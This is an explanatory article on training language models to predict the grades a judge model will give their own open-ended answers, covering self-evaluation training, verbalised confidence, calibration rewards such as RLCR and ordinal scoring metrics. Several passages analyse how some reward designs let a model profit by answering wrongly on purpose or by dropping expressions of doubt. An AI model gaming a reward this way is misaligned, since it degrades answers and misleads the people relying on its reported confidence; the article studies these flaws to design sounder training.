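# Training language models to predict how their own open-ended answers will be graded

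## What does it mean for a model to predict its own grade?

A large language model can answer a question and then predict the marks a separate grader will give that answer. Open-ended prompts have no answer key, so the prediction can only be checked against the grader's marks. The grader is usually a second language model, called a judge, that rates answers according to written instructions.

*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion parameters, was asked "What type of rifle is an AK-47?" It replied that the AK-47 is a bullpup, a rifle whose action and magazine sit behind the trigger. This is false, because the magazine of an AK-47 sits in front of the trigger. The model then predicted that its answer would be graded 8 out of 9 for both helpfulness and correctness. The judge, GPT-5.4, gave it 2 for helpfulness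 and 1 for correctness.

### The task

The rifle example has all the parts of the task. The AK-47 question has a right answer, but the setup has no stored copy of it for a program to compare with the response. The model writes its response and, directly after it, a block of five whole numbers from 0 to 9. These are its self-scores, one for each of five qualities, or attributes. The researchers cut the block off and send the judge the conversation and the bare response. The judge returns five whole numbers of its own, the judge scores, and the model has done well if the two sets of numbers are close.

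The model scores itself after writing its answer, so it predicts the grade of that specific answer rather than the difficulty of the question. The judge never sees these self-scores, so the model cannot raise its grade by predicting a high one.

The model and the judge get different information, though. Zhang and colleagues give the model a one-line definition of each attribute and a few worked examples of the format. They give the judge the same definitions plus some guidance, for instance that a missing important fact should lower the correctness score even if nothing in the answer is false. They also give the judge other responses to the same prompt, when available, with the scores that human raters gave, so the judge's score can depend on material the model doesn't have. The human scores originally ran from 0 to 4, and Zhang and colleagues doubled them to fit the wider scale, so the reference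 scores can only be 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. The judge also gives scores of 5 and 9, for which it has no reference responses.

A model that could reliably predict its grade could pick the best of its drafts, withhold an answer with a low predicted grade, or pass a hard prompt to a stronger model, all without calling the judge.

### The five attributes

The five attributes come from NVIDIA, which used them in its dataset *HelpSteer* (2023). Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected a second, more careful set of ratings for *HelpSteer2*. About 1,000 annotators in the United States took part, at least three of them rated each response, and the final dataset has 21,362 responses. The table summarizes the annotators' instructions. Its last column gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness in the final dataset, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relation and 0 means no linear relation.

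| Attribute | A response that earns 0 | A response that earns 4 | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Misses what the user wanted | Fully meets the spirit of the request | 1 |
| Correctness | Entirely wrong, or attempts a different task | Accurate, with no necessary detail missing | 0.94 |
| Coherence | Incomprehensible | Clear and self-consistent throughout | 0.50 |
| Complexity | Language that a child can follow | Language of an expert in the field | 0.18 |
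| Verbosity | As short as it can be | Long or wordy for what the user asked | 0.06 |

More helpfulness, correctness or coherence always improves a response, but more verbosity does not always do so. In one worked example from the instructions, a user pastes in a paragraph about a pop song and asks, yes or no, whether it contains religious comments. The one-word answer "No" scores 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 0 for complexity and verbosity. A second response gives the same answer in a full sentence, which raises its verbosity to 2 and lowers its helpfulness to 3. Training that pushed verbosity upwards would make this answer worse. Complexity is similar, since its best level depends on the reader. Wang and colleagues found that one of their models wrote better responses when they requested a 2 for both complexity and verbosity than when they requested a 4.

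Zhang and colleagues therefore average only helpfulness, correctness and coherence to measure answer quality, and they tell the judge that complexity and verbosity describe an answer and are not targets. The model still has to predict all five scores. It gains nothing by writing a more verbose answer, but its prediction of how verbose the judge will find the answer can still be right or wrong.

The line between the two groups is less clear than it sounds. When Wang and colleagues searched for the weighting of predicted attributes that best identified the better of two responses on a benchmark, complexity got a positive weight (0.55) and verbosity a negative one (−0.4). The two projects also define complexity slightly differently. NVIDIA's annotators rated vocabulary and sentence structure, while Zhang and colleagues' judge rates the intellectual depth needed to write the response, so a deep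 point in plain words would get different scores under the two definitions.

The lower half of the table shows the same model's full scores for the rifle question after Self-Evaluation Elicitation (SEE), the training method that Zhang and colleagues propose. After this training, the model correctly described the AK-47 as a gas-operated, magazine-fed assault rifle.

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
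|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training: self-scores | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Before training: judge scores | 2 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| After SEE: self-scores | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| After SEE: judge scores | 8 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 4 |

The bullpup answer got an 8 for coherence from the judge as well. It reads perfectly well and happens to be false. The average gap between self-scores and judge scores is 3.4 points before training and 0.8 after, and Zhang and colleagues present the case as one of self-assessment coming into line with quality. But the self-scores barely moved: four of the five are identical and the other changed by a single point. The gap closed because the answer got better. Had the trained model simply repeated its old numbers under the new answer, the average gap would have been 1.0. So the case is a good illustration of the task and rather weak evidence of improved prediction.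 (Zhang and colleagues give a second example in which the self-scores do come down, and they call that one the more informative of the two.)

### The training vocabulary

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model, which continues text but has no particular habit of answering questions. Any further training is called post-training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference it makes with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B completes the line with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had post-training, replies in two sentences and stops.

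The model in the rifle example is a base model. It produces an answer and a block of scores only because its prompt contains instructions and a few finished examples to continue from, a technique called few-shot prompting.

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest kind of post-training. The trainer supplies finished responses, and the model learns to predict them token by token, just as it did in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model instead samples its own response, called a rollout, and something outside the model assigns it a number, called the reward. The update then makes the tokens of high-reward rollouts more likely and those of low-reward rollouts less likely. The reward can come from a program that checks a known answer, a separate model trained on human preferences, or a judge. In the simplest case, the whole response gets one number, which doesn't show which sentences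 raised or lowered it.

A reward of 0.6 means little on its own, since some prompts are easy and almost any response to them scores well. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, deals with this by sampling several responses to the same prompt and comparing them with each other. If the rewards in the group are $r_1, \dots, r_G$, response $i$ gets the value

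$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

and this value, the advantage, decides how strongly and in which direction the update pushes. Suppose four responses earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.14, so the worst response gets −1.41, the best gets +1.41, and the two in the middle get 0. If all four had earned the same reward, the comparison would have given the model nothing to learn from. Zhang and colleagues use GRPO with eight responses per prompt.

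Distillation means training one model on the output of another, usually stronger, model. In the strict, older sense, the student learns to match the teacher's whole probability distribution over next tokens. Lambert notes that people now use the word loosely for any training on a stronger model's outputs. In SEE, the teacher is the judge, and it outputs only five digits per response. The trainer replaces the model's own digits in the score block with the judge's, and the model learns to produce them. This is a form of on-policy distillation because the student writes the responses that the teacher grades.

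### Truth, opinion and the judge's number

LLM judges came into use because human ratings are expensive. The case for replacing human raters with them rests largely on *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which compared judges with 58 experts and thousands of public volunteers. Strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. The paper measured agreement on which answers people prefer, so it doesn't establish whether a judge and a person would give an answer the same score for verbosity.

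The same research found that judges had systematic biases related to an answer's position, its length, and whether the judge itself wrote it, as *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) recounts. Even the best judges still deviate systematically from human ratings, according to *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026). *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) adds that the early results for large models do not establish that smaller ones are reliable.

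So a model could forecast whether an answer is true, what people will think of it, or what score a given judge will assign. These often differ, but in the rifle example they roughly agree. The answer is false, a reader who knew rifles would presumably think little of it, and GPT-5.4 marked it down.

For many open-ended prompts, the quality of an answer has little to do with truth. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and nobody can look up which poem is better, although most readers will have a preference. People also judge answers differently, so there is no single human opinion to aim at. Wang and colleagues measured agreement between their annotators with a statistic on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.79 for helpfulness but only 0.43 for coherence and for complexity, and that was after they had excluded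 about half of their annotations. Even the correctness ratings record what annotators believed, since the instructions gave them a box to tick when they could not verify a key claim.

A judge score is even narrower, because it is the score one model gives under one set of instructions, and a different judge may score the same answer differently. When Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rescore the untrained model's answers on one benchmark, the average over the three quality attributes was about 5.7 points, compared with about 7.1 under GPT-5.4.

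A self-score predicts only the judge's grade, whereas the more familiar practice of asking a model how confident it is aims to estimate whether the answer is true. If the judge had also misclassified the AK-47 as a bullpup, it might well have given the false answer an 8 for both helpfulness and correctness, and the model's forecast would have been exactly right. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not measure agreement with human preferences, because every evaluator in their experiments is a language model.

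## How does this differ from asking a model how confident it is?

Researchers have studied stated confidence for longer than they have studied forecasts of a judge's scores, mostly using questions with a known answer. The model answers and gives a probability that its answer is right, and the researchers check the answer against a key. Research on forecasting scores reuses much of this work, including some of its measures and part of its training method, but some of the reused parts only work when there is a key.

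### From P(True) to stated percentages

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues showed a model its own proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true, and measured the probability the model gave to the word "True". Researchers now call this probability P(True). It was fairly well calibrated for large models on many tasks, according to Tran's *Not One Belief* (2026), so about 70% of the answers with a P(True) near 70% were right. The method needs the model's token probabilities, which commercial providers often don't release.

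Verbalised confidence avoids this problem because the model writes its confidence as ordinary text, either as a number or as a phrase. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to do this. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) explains that the training target was the model's measured accuracy. Tian and colleagues (2023) then found that, for models trained on human preferences, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) describes the two prompts they tried. One asks for an answer and a confidence, and the other asks for several guesses with a probability for each, which reduces overconfidence because the model has to consider alternatives. However, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that stated confidence was often too high, although more capable models did better.

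These methods don't all measure the same thing. Tran took four confidence signals from the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When the user repeatedly asked it to answer again, its stated confidence fell even though its accuracy stayed flat. The probability it assigned to the words of its answer often rose, and P(True) barely changed. The fall in stated confidence was mostly specific to this model, but it still seems true that two papers can both report "confidence" and have numbers that shouldn't be compared.

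### Three measures for right-or-wrong answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions. On five of them it states 90% confidence and gets four right. On the other five it states 50% and gets two right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, usually ten, and takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. It then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers, so a perfect score is 0. Here the gap is 10 points in both bins, so the ECE is 0.10.

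The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. The average over all ten answers is 0.21.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The ten answers form 24 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 and ties in 10, which gives 17/24, or 0.71. A value of 0.5 means the confidences carry no information about which answers are right.

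The table compares this model with two constant predictors, which state the same confidence every time. All three get the same six answers right.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 50%, as above | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| 60% every time | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 100% every time | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

A model that always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time has a perfect expected calibration error (ECE), but its confidence doesn't help tell a good answer from a bad one. ECE also depends on how many bins the researcher chooses.

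The Brier score penalizes both faults. It is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. But the score also depends on how hard the questions are. A model that is right 95% of the time gets a Brier score below 0.05 by writing "95%" after every answer.

### How well do recent models do?

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) built *Confidence Bench* to test this on commercial models. It has 200 multiple-choice questions, which they keep private so that the questions don't end up in training data. A quarter of them test spatial reasoning and a quarter test multi-step arithmetic. Another quarter ask for an exact word from a well-known text. The rest ask about things that nobody could work out without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each of 15 models went through the set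 three times and gave an answer from A to D with a probability from 0 to 100. Guessing at random and stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103 (lower is better). Five of the 15 models did worse than a model would by guessing at random and reporting its confidence honestly, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. The test doesn't include models released since it was run.

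ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 82.7%, is not the best calibrated. That is thin evidence, since it ties with Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places. Their human volunteer makes the point better. He or she had internet access and one minute per question, got 70.5% right, and still scored 0.105. A constant predictor with the volunteer's accuracy would have scored 0.208, and one with Gemini's accuracy 0.143. So the volunteer's confidence did much more work than Gemini's did, though this is one person on one set of questions.

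Small open models seem to be worse at stating their confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on a maths training set. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and stated confidence clustered at high values even for wrong answers. On eight maths benchmarks, Qwen3-8B got 59.3% of its answers right, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.34. On eight general reasoning benchmarks, it got 45.4% right, with an ECE of 0.47.

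### Rewarding honest confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable questions gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and a confident error costs no more than a hesitant one. Damani and colleagues changed the reward and called the result Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, writes a short analysis of what might be wrong, and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

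$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

which is correctness minus the Brier penalty.

If the reward contained only the Brier penalty, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues note that some earlier methods, which trained only for calibration, can be exploited in this way.

The correctness term removes the problem. Take an answer with probability $p$ of being right. The expected reward is

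$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)\,q^2 \;=\; 2pq - q^2 \;=\; p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For a given answer, the expected reward is highest when $q = p$, because any other confidence lowers it by $(q-p)^2$. The maximum is $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if the model states 70% confidence and 0.40 if it claims certainty. An answer with a 40% chance earns at most 0.16 on average, and a deliberate error earns at most 0.

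Logarithmic loss is also a proper scoring rule, and it breaks this. With honest confidence, the expected reward becomes

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

The average reward is 0 at $p = 0$, falls until $p$ is about 0.27, and stays below 0 until $p$ is about 0.65. If the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model earns −0.07 on average by giving it. It would do better to answer wrongly on purpose with 0% confidence, which earns 0.

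The problem arises because both rules penalise a right answer given with low confidence more than a wrong answer given with the same confidence. Under the Brier score, the difference is $1 - 2q$, which never exceeds 1, so a correctness bonus of 1 always offsets it. Under log loss, the difference grows without limit as $q$ approaches 0. A larger bonus would shrink the range of $p$ where the incentive points the wrong way, but no finite bonus would eliminate it.

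Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, using 20,000 training questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions, and both from another third, so that the model would see questions it had good reason to be unsure about. The table shows their results on HotpotQA and the averages over six datasets not used in training, which cover trivia, maths, science and common sense. The classifier is a second copy of the base model, trained only to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

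| | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Unfamiliar tasks: accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary RL | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary RL plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

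The row for ordinary RL shows the scores a model would get if it claimed 100% confidence every time. The ECE and Brier score both equal the error rate, and the AUROC is exactly at chance. RLCR reduces ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowers accuracy by about one point.

That drop in ECE is the headline result, but a constant predictor could match it. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always said so would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of about 0.235. RLCR's Brier score of 0.21 is only a little better than that. So most of the improvement on HotpotQA could come from learning the right average level of confidence, and the AUROC of 0.69 is the better evidence that the model also learned something about which of its answers were right. (The average token probability of the answers does slightly better on this measure, at 0.72, despite an ECE of 0.36.)

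The results on unfamiliar tasks are more impressive. Ordinary RL left the model worse calibrated on them than before training, whereas RLCR roughly halved the base model's calibration error. RLCR also beat the classifier, which needs a second large model. Its ECE of 0.21 is still high, as Damani and colleagues say.

Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from the instruction to think about uncertainty. When the RLCR model skipped the written analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model trained with ordinary RL lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

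Wang, Ma and Liu had weaker results with the same reward. They applied it to three other models, tested them on medical, general-knowledge and HotpotQA questions, and got average calibration errors between 0.23 and 0.32. Calibration improved when the model had to spread its probability over all the answers it could think of, plus "None of the above". On the tasks without a fixed list of options, this cut the error to between 0.08 and 0.09.

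Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and lowered its ECE from 0.34 to 0.14 on maths and from 0.47 to 0.31 on general reasoning. Their explanation for the remaining error is that reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model actually produces. The theorem describes the best policy, and a model that almost never writes "30%" gets very few chances to find out that "30%" would have paid. After training, the model was 39.1% less accurate on one maths benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. (They also write that AUROC failed to rise during this training. Their own table of benchmark results has it rising from 0.72 to 0.82 on maths, so the failure can't have been general.)

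To address this, they add supervised fine-tuning before RLCR. They sample 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence to the average of the question's success rate and the response's own score (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question 40% of the time, its right answers get a target of 0.7 and its wrong ones 0.2. They then balance the training set so that each target value appears equally often. After this fine-tuning, RLCR reached an ECE of 0.09 on maths and 0.18 on general reasoning.

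### Training a model to predict its own reward

Two other methods come closer to predicting a grade, because the model's target is the reward itself. Both still rely on an answer key.

In *Post-Completion Learning for Language Models*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a model to follow its answer with a marker, an evaluation of the answer, and the rewards it expects to receive. In use, generation stops at the marker, so users don't see the evaluation and it takes no extra compute. The predictions are meant to improve the model's answers.

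The training combines supervised examples, including evaluations by a stronger model, with reinforcement learning on the sum of three rewards. One is 1 if the answer matches the key. Another is 1 if the output has all its required parts. The third is a consistency reward,

$$R_c = 1 - |R_{\text{pred}} - R_{\text{true}}|$$

which compares the predicted rewards with the real ones.

This closely resembles RLCR's penalty, but it uses the absolute difference instead of the squared one, which changes which prediction earns the most reward. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model predicts a correctness reward of 0.7, it gets an average consistency reward of 0.58. If it predicts 1, it gets an average of 0.70. The best prediction is 1 whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong, and 0 whenever it is more likely wrong. The method therefore trains the model to predict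 either right or wrong and gives it no reason to express doubt.

The incentive to answer correctly also weakens. An answer that has a 40% chance of being right, and that the model labels as wrong, receives on average 0.4 for correctness and 0.6 for consistency. An answer that is certain to be wrong, with the same label, receives 0 for correctness and 1 for consistency. Both total 1, so these two rewards don't favor the better answer when its chance of being right is below 50%.

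Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, don't have the model write a prediction at all. They pick a token that the model never uses and look at the probability the model gives it immediately after the end of a solution. The score is

$$r_s = \beta\left[\log \pi_\theta(z \mid x, y) - c_{\text{ref}}\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(z \mid x, y)$ is the probability of the unused token $z$ after problem $x$ and solution $y$, $c_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's average log-probability for the same token, and $\beta$ sets the scale. Training uses a squared-error loss to push this score towards 1 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning on maths problems.

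The original model gives such tokens a probability below $e^{-20}$, so the score can vary widely. If $\beta$ were 0.1, a score of 1 would mean that the token had become about 22,000 times more likely, and the model would still almost never write it. Reading the score takes at most one extra token, whereas a separate round of self-checking requires generating a second response.

Squared error normally trains the score towards the probability that the solution is right, but Yang and colleagues reweight the loss so that right and wrong solutions count equally in each training step. If 80% of solutions are right, a solution with an 80% chance of being right then has a target of about 0.5. The score can still rank solutions well, but it has to be corrected for the reweighting before it can be read as a probability. It also doesn't appear in the text, so reading it requires access to the token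 probabilities.

### What "open-ended" usually means

Work on stated confidence does cover questions described as open-ended. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026), for example, Wang, Xiao and colleagues put questions from three datasets to five commercial models and collected 50 answers to each question. GPT-5.4 then grouped the answers by meaning. The researchers used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence, rather than a confidence the model stated. In their preferred version, they use half the samples to identify the most common answer and the other half to measure how common it is, because the answer that comes out most common in a small sample usually does so partly by chance.

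This confidence had a lower calibration error than stated confidence in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. Errors for stated confidence ranged from 0.20 (Claude Opus 4.6 on short factual questions) to 0.81 (a Mistral model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions). The higher errors may be somewhat inflated, because Wang, Xiao and colleagues counted any confidence they couldn't parse as 100%. Answers that agree can also be wrong. On the short factual questions, Claude's repeated answers agreed with each other about 84% of the time, but its accuracy was 48%.

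Every question in these datasets has a reference answer, and "open-ended" means that the model writes its answer freely instead of choosing from a list. The same is true of the two "open-set" tasks that Wang, Ma and Liu use, one of which is HotpotQA. The method also needs answers that fall into groups with the same meaning. Fifty answers to a question about a date might form three groups, but if the model wrote fifty poems about a goldfish, each would be its own group, and the size of the largest group would not indicate whether the poems were any good.

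### Replacing the key with a judge

Zhang and colleagues use the same format as this work, an answer followed by numbers about it. Wang, Luo and colleagues ran RLCR with the confidence as a whole number from 0 to 9, which looks just like a self-score. But an 8 in their experiment means a high probability that the answer is right, while an 8 in Zhang and colleagues' experiment predicts the answer's grade. A model could be certain that its answer will get a 5, but it can't express that certainty in the score block.

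When an answer is either right or wrong, one probability is a complete forecast. A grade from 0 to 9 has ten possible values, and a single digit doesn't show how likely each one is. A self-score of 6 fits an answer that always gets a 6 and one that is equally likely to get a 3 or a 9 equally well. A complete forecast would need ten probabilities for each of the five attributes, or fifty numbers instead of the five the model now writes.

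RLCR's guarantee doesn't survive this change. Suppose a trainer kept the reward's form and replaced correctness with $s$, the judge's score divided by 9. (Zhang and colleagues use a different reward.) The best prediction would be the average score, and the expected reward would then be

$$\mathbb{E}[s] - \mathrm{Var}(s)$$

With right-or-wrong outcomes the variance is $p(1-p)$, which gives $p^2$ again, so the answer more likely to be right always earns the higher reward. But grades can have the same average and very different spreads. An answer that always gets a 5 would earn 0.56, while an answer that gets a 2 or a 9 with equal chance averages 5.5 and would earn only 0.46. The reward would favour the predictable answer over the one that is better on average. How much this matters in practice depends on how much the spread of grades varies between answers to the same prompt.

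ECE and AUROC are designed for answers that are either right or wrong, so ordered ratings need other measures. The distinction between calibration and discrimination still applies, and the constant predictor becomes an even more important baseline. If a judge gives most answers a 7 or an 8, a model that predicts 7 every time will usually be close, even though it hasn't assessed its answers.

The two approaches also differ in whether the target can be checked against a correct answer. Research on confidence uses language-model judges too. Damani and colleagues, for example, used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to mark the trivia answers, but they gave it the correct answer and asked only whether the response matched. Anyone with the answer key can therefore find and correct the judge's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues have no answer key, so their judge's mistakes become part of the target.

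## What does calibration mean on an ordered rating scale?

The definition of calibration for right-or-wrong answers doesn't apply directly to self-scores, because a self-score isn't a probability. Calling self-scores "calibrated" can therefore mean several different things.

Suppose a judge gives ten answers these scores on one attribute: 8, 8, 8, 7, 7, 7, 6, 6, 4 and 2. One model predicts 7 for all ten. A second model predicts two points too low each time, giving 6, 6, 6, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 2 and 0. The first model has a smaller average error, 1.3 points against 2, but its self-scores don't distinguish better answers from worse ones. The second model's self-scores rank the answers correctly, and adding 2 to each would make them exact.

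### Four properties and their measures

Closeness is how near the self-scores are to the judge scores. The usual measure is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the gap. It is easy to read, but a constant predictor can also do well on it. Quadratic weighted kappa allows for this by comparing the squared gaps with the gaps that random pairing would produce:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(s_i - j_i)^2}{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{k}(s_i - j_k)^2}$$

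Here $s_i$ is the self-score of answer $i$ and $j_i$ is its judge score. A kappa of 1 means every prediction is exact, and 0 means the predictions match the judge scores of their own answers no better than those of the other answers. Wang, Dong and colleagues used this statistic to measure agreement between the HelpSteer2 annotators, because a disagreement between ratings of 0 and 4 should count for much more than one between 0 and 1.

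Self-scores must be unbiased at each stated level. Among all answers with a self-score of 6, the judge scores should average 6, and likewise for the other levels. Checking only the overall average would miss errors that cancel out, as when a model gives half its answers an 8 and the other half a 4, but the judge scores average 6 in both halves. Unbiased self-scores can still be far from the judge's scores on individual answers. If the judge gives a 2 to half the answers with a self-score of 5 and an 8 to the rest, the self-score is unbiased but always off by three points. Checking each level also takes plenty of data, since a model that writes 8 most of the time leaves few answers for estimating the average judge score at 3.

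A model could also state a probability for each possible grade. These forecasts are calibrated if, among answers with the same forecast, the judge gives each grade as often as predicted. This is a stricter condition than an unbiased average, because the forecast must also get the spread right. The ranked probability score, explained below, measures how good such forecasts are.

Discrimination is the ability to rank better answers above worse ones, whatever numbers the model uses. Researchers measure it with a rank correlation. Spearman's is the ordinary correlation between the ranks of the predicted scores and the ranks of the judge's scores. Kendall's is the share of answer pairs that the model orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. Many answers tie on a ten-level scale (7 of the 45 pairs in the example have the same judge score), so researchers normally use a variant of Kendall's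 measure that adjusts for ties.

| | Always 7 | Right order, two points low |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Exact matches | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0 | 0.63 |
| Bias at each stated level | 0.7 too high | 2 too low |
| Rank correlation | undefined, since all predictions tie | 1 |

Which model is better depends on the use. Only the ranking matters for picking the best of several drafts, so the second model is ideal and the constant predictor is useless. The predicted values matter too if the goal is to withhold every answer with a predicted grade below 5. The second model would withhold the answers that the judge scored 4 and 2, but also both answers that the judge scored 6.

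### What a single number reports

Now suppose the ten scores describe a model's uncertainty about one answer. The model gives a 30% chance to an 8, 30% to a 7, 20% to a 6, and 10% each to a 4 and a 2. Which self-score should it write?

If the penalty is squared error, the best prediction is the mean, 6.3, and the best whole number is 6. If the penalty is absolute error, the best prediction is the median, 7. If only an exact match counts, the best prediction is the mode, and here 7 and 8 tie. So the best prediction can be 6, 7 or 8, depending on the penalty, and a model that predicts 6 and one that predicts 8 may assign the same probability to every grade.

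*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) uses a simulation to show that an evaluation can be badly misleading when its error measure doesn't match the statistic being forecast. Three forecasters predict a volatile asset value 100,000 times. The statistician knows the process behind the data and always states the true mean. The optimist always says 5 and the pessimist always says 0.05. The statistician has the lowest squared error, at 5.07, compared with 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist has the lowest absolute error, at 0.96 compared with the statistician's 0.97, despite ignoring the data. This happens because stating the median minimizes expected absolute error, and the distribution is so skewed that its median is less than half its mean. A forecaster with the statistician's knowledge who states the median instead gets an absolute error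 of 0.86.

Gneiting concludes that an evaluator should either tell forecasters in advance how they will be scored or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean. Zhang and colleagues do neither in their prompt, although training can convey the scoring rule indirectly.

The error also depends on how a program turns the model's probabilities for the ten digits into a prediction. A program that always takes the most probable digit reports the mode. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (2024) points out that the mode suits exact matching, while the mean suits squared error. Both that paper and *TRACT* (2025) describe calculating the mean by multiplying each digit by its probability and adding the results. On Amazon reviews, the mean was in many cases closer to the human rating than the mode was. Even if the model's probabilities are exactly right, drawing a digit at random according to them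 doubles the expected squared error compared with reporting the mean, from 3.41 to 6.82 in the example.

### Scoring a whole distribution

A forecast that gives a probability for each of the ten ratings avoids the choice between mean, median and mode, but it needs a different measure. The Brier score extends to ten ratings but ignores their order. If the judge gives a 2, a forecast that puts most of its probability on 3 gets the same Brier score as one that puts the same probability on 9.

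The ranked probability score (RPS) fixes this by using cumulative probabilities. For $K$ levels numbered from 0,

$$\text{RPS} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=0}^{K-2}\left(P_k - Y_k\right)^2$$

where $P_k$ is the predicted probability of a score of $k$ or lower, and $Y_k$ is 1 if the actual score is $k$ or lower and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. With two levels it reduces to the Brier score. It is also strictly proper, as *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) notes, so only the true distribution gets the best expected score.

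Weather forecasters have long used the RPS. Galdran (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers*, argues for using it to evaluate models that grade medical images. In his example, an image's true grade is the lowest of three. One forecast gives the grades, from lowest to highest, probabilities of 1/4, 3/4 and 0, and another gives them 1/4, 0 and 3/4. The Brier score and log loss are the same for both. The RPS is 0.28 for the first and 0.56 for the second, which puts 3/4 on the grade furthest from the true one. Galdran prints 1/8 and 1/4, which are the correct values for the forecasts (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 0, 1/2), but the second forecast scores worse either way. In his experiments, removing the predictions with the worst RPS improved the quadratic weighted kappa of the rest faster than removing those with the worst Brier score or log loss.

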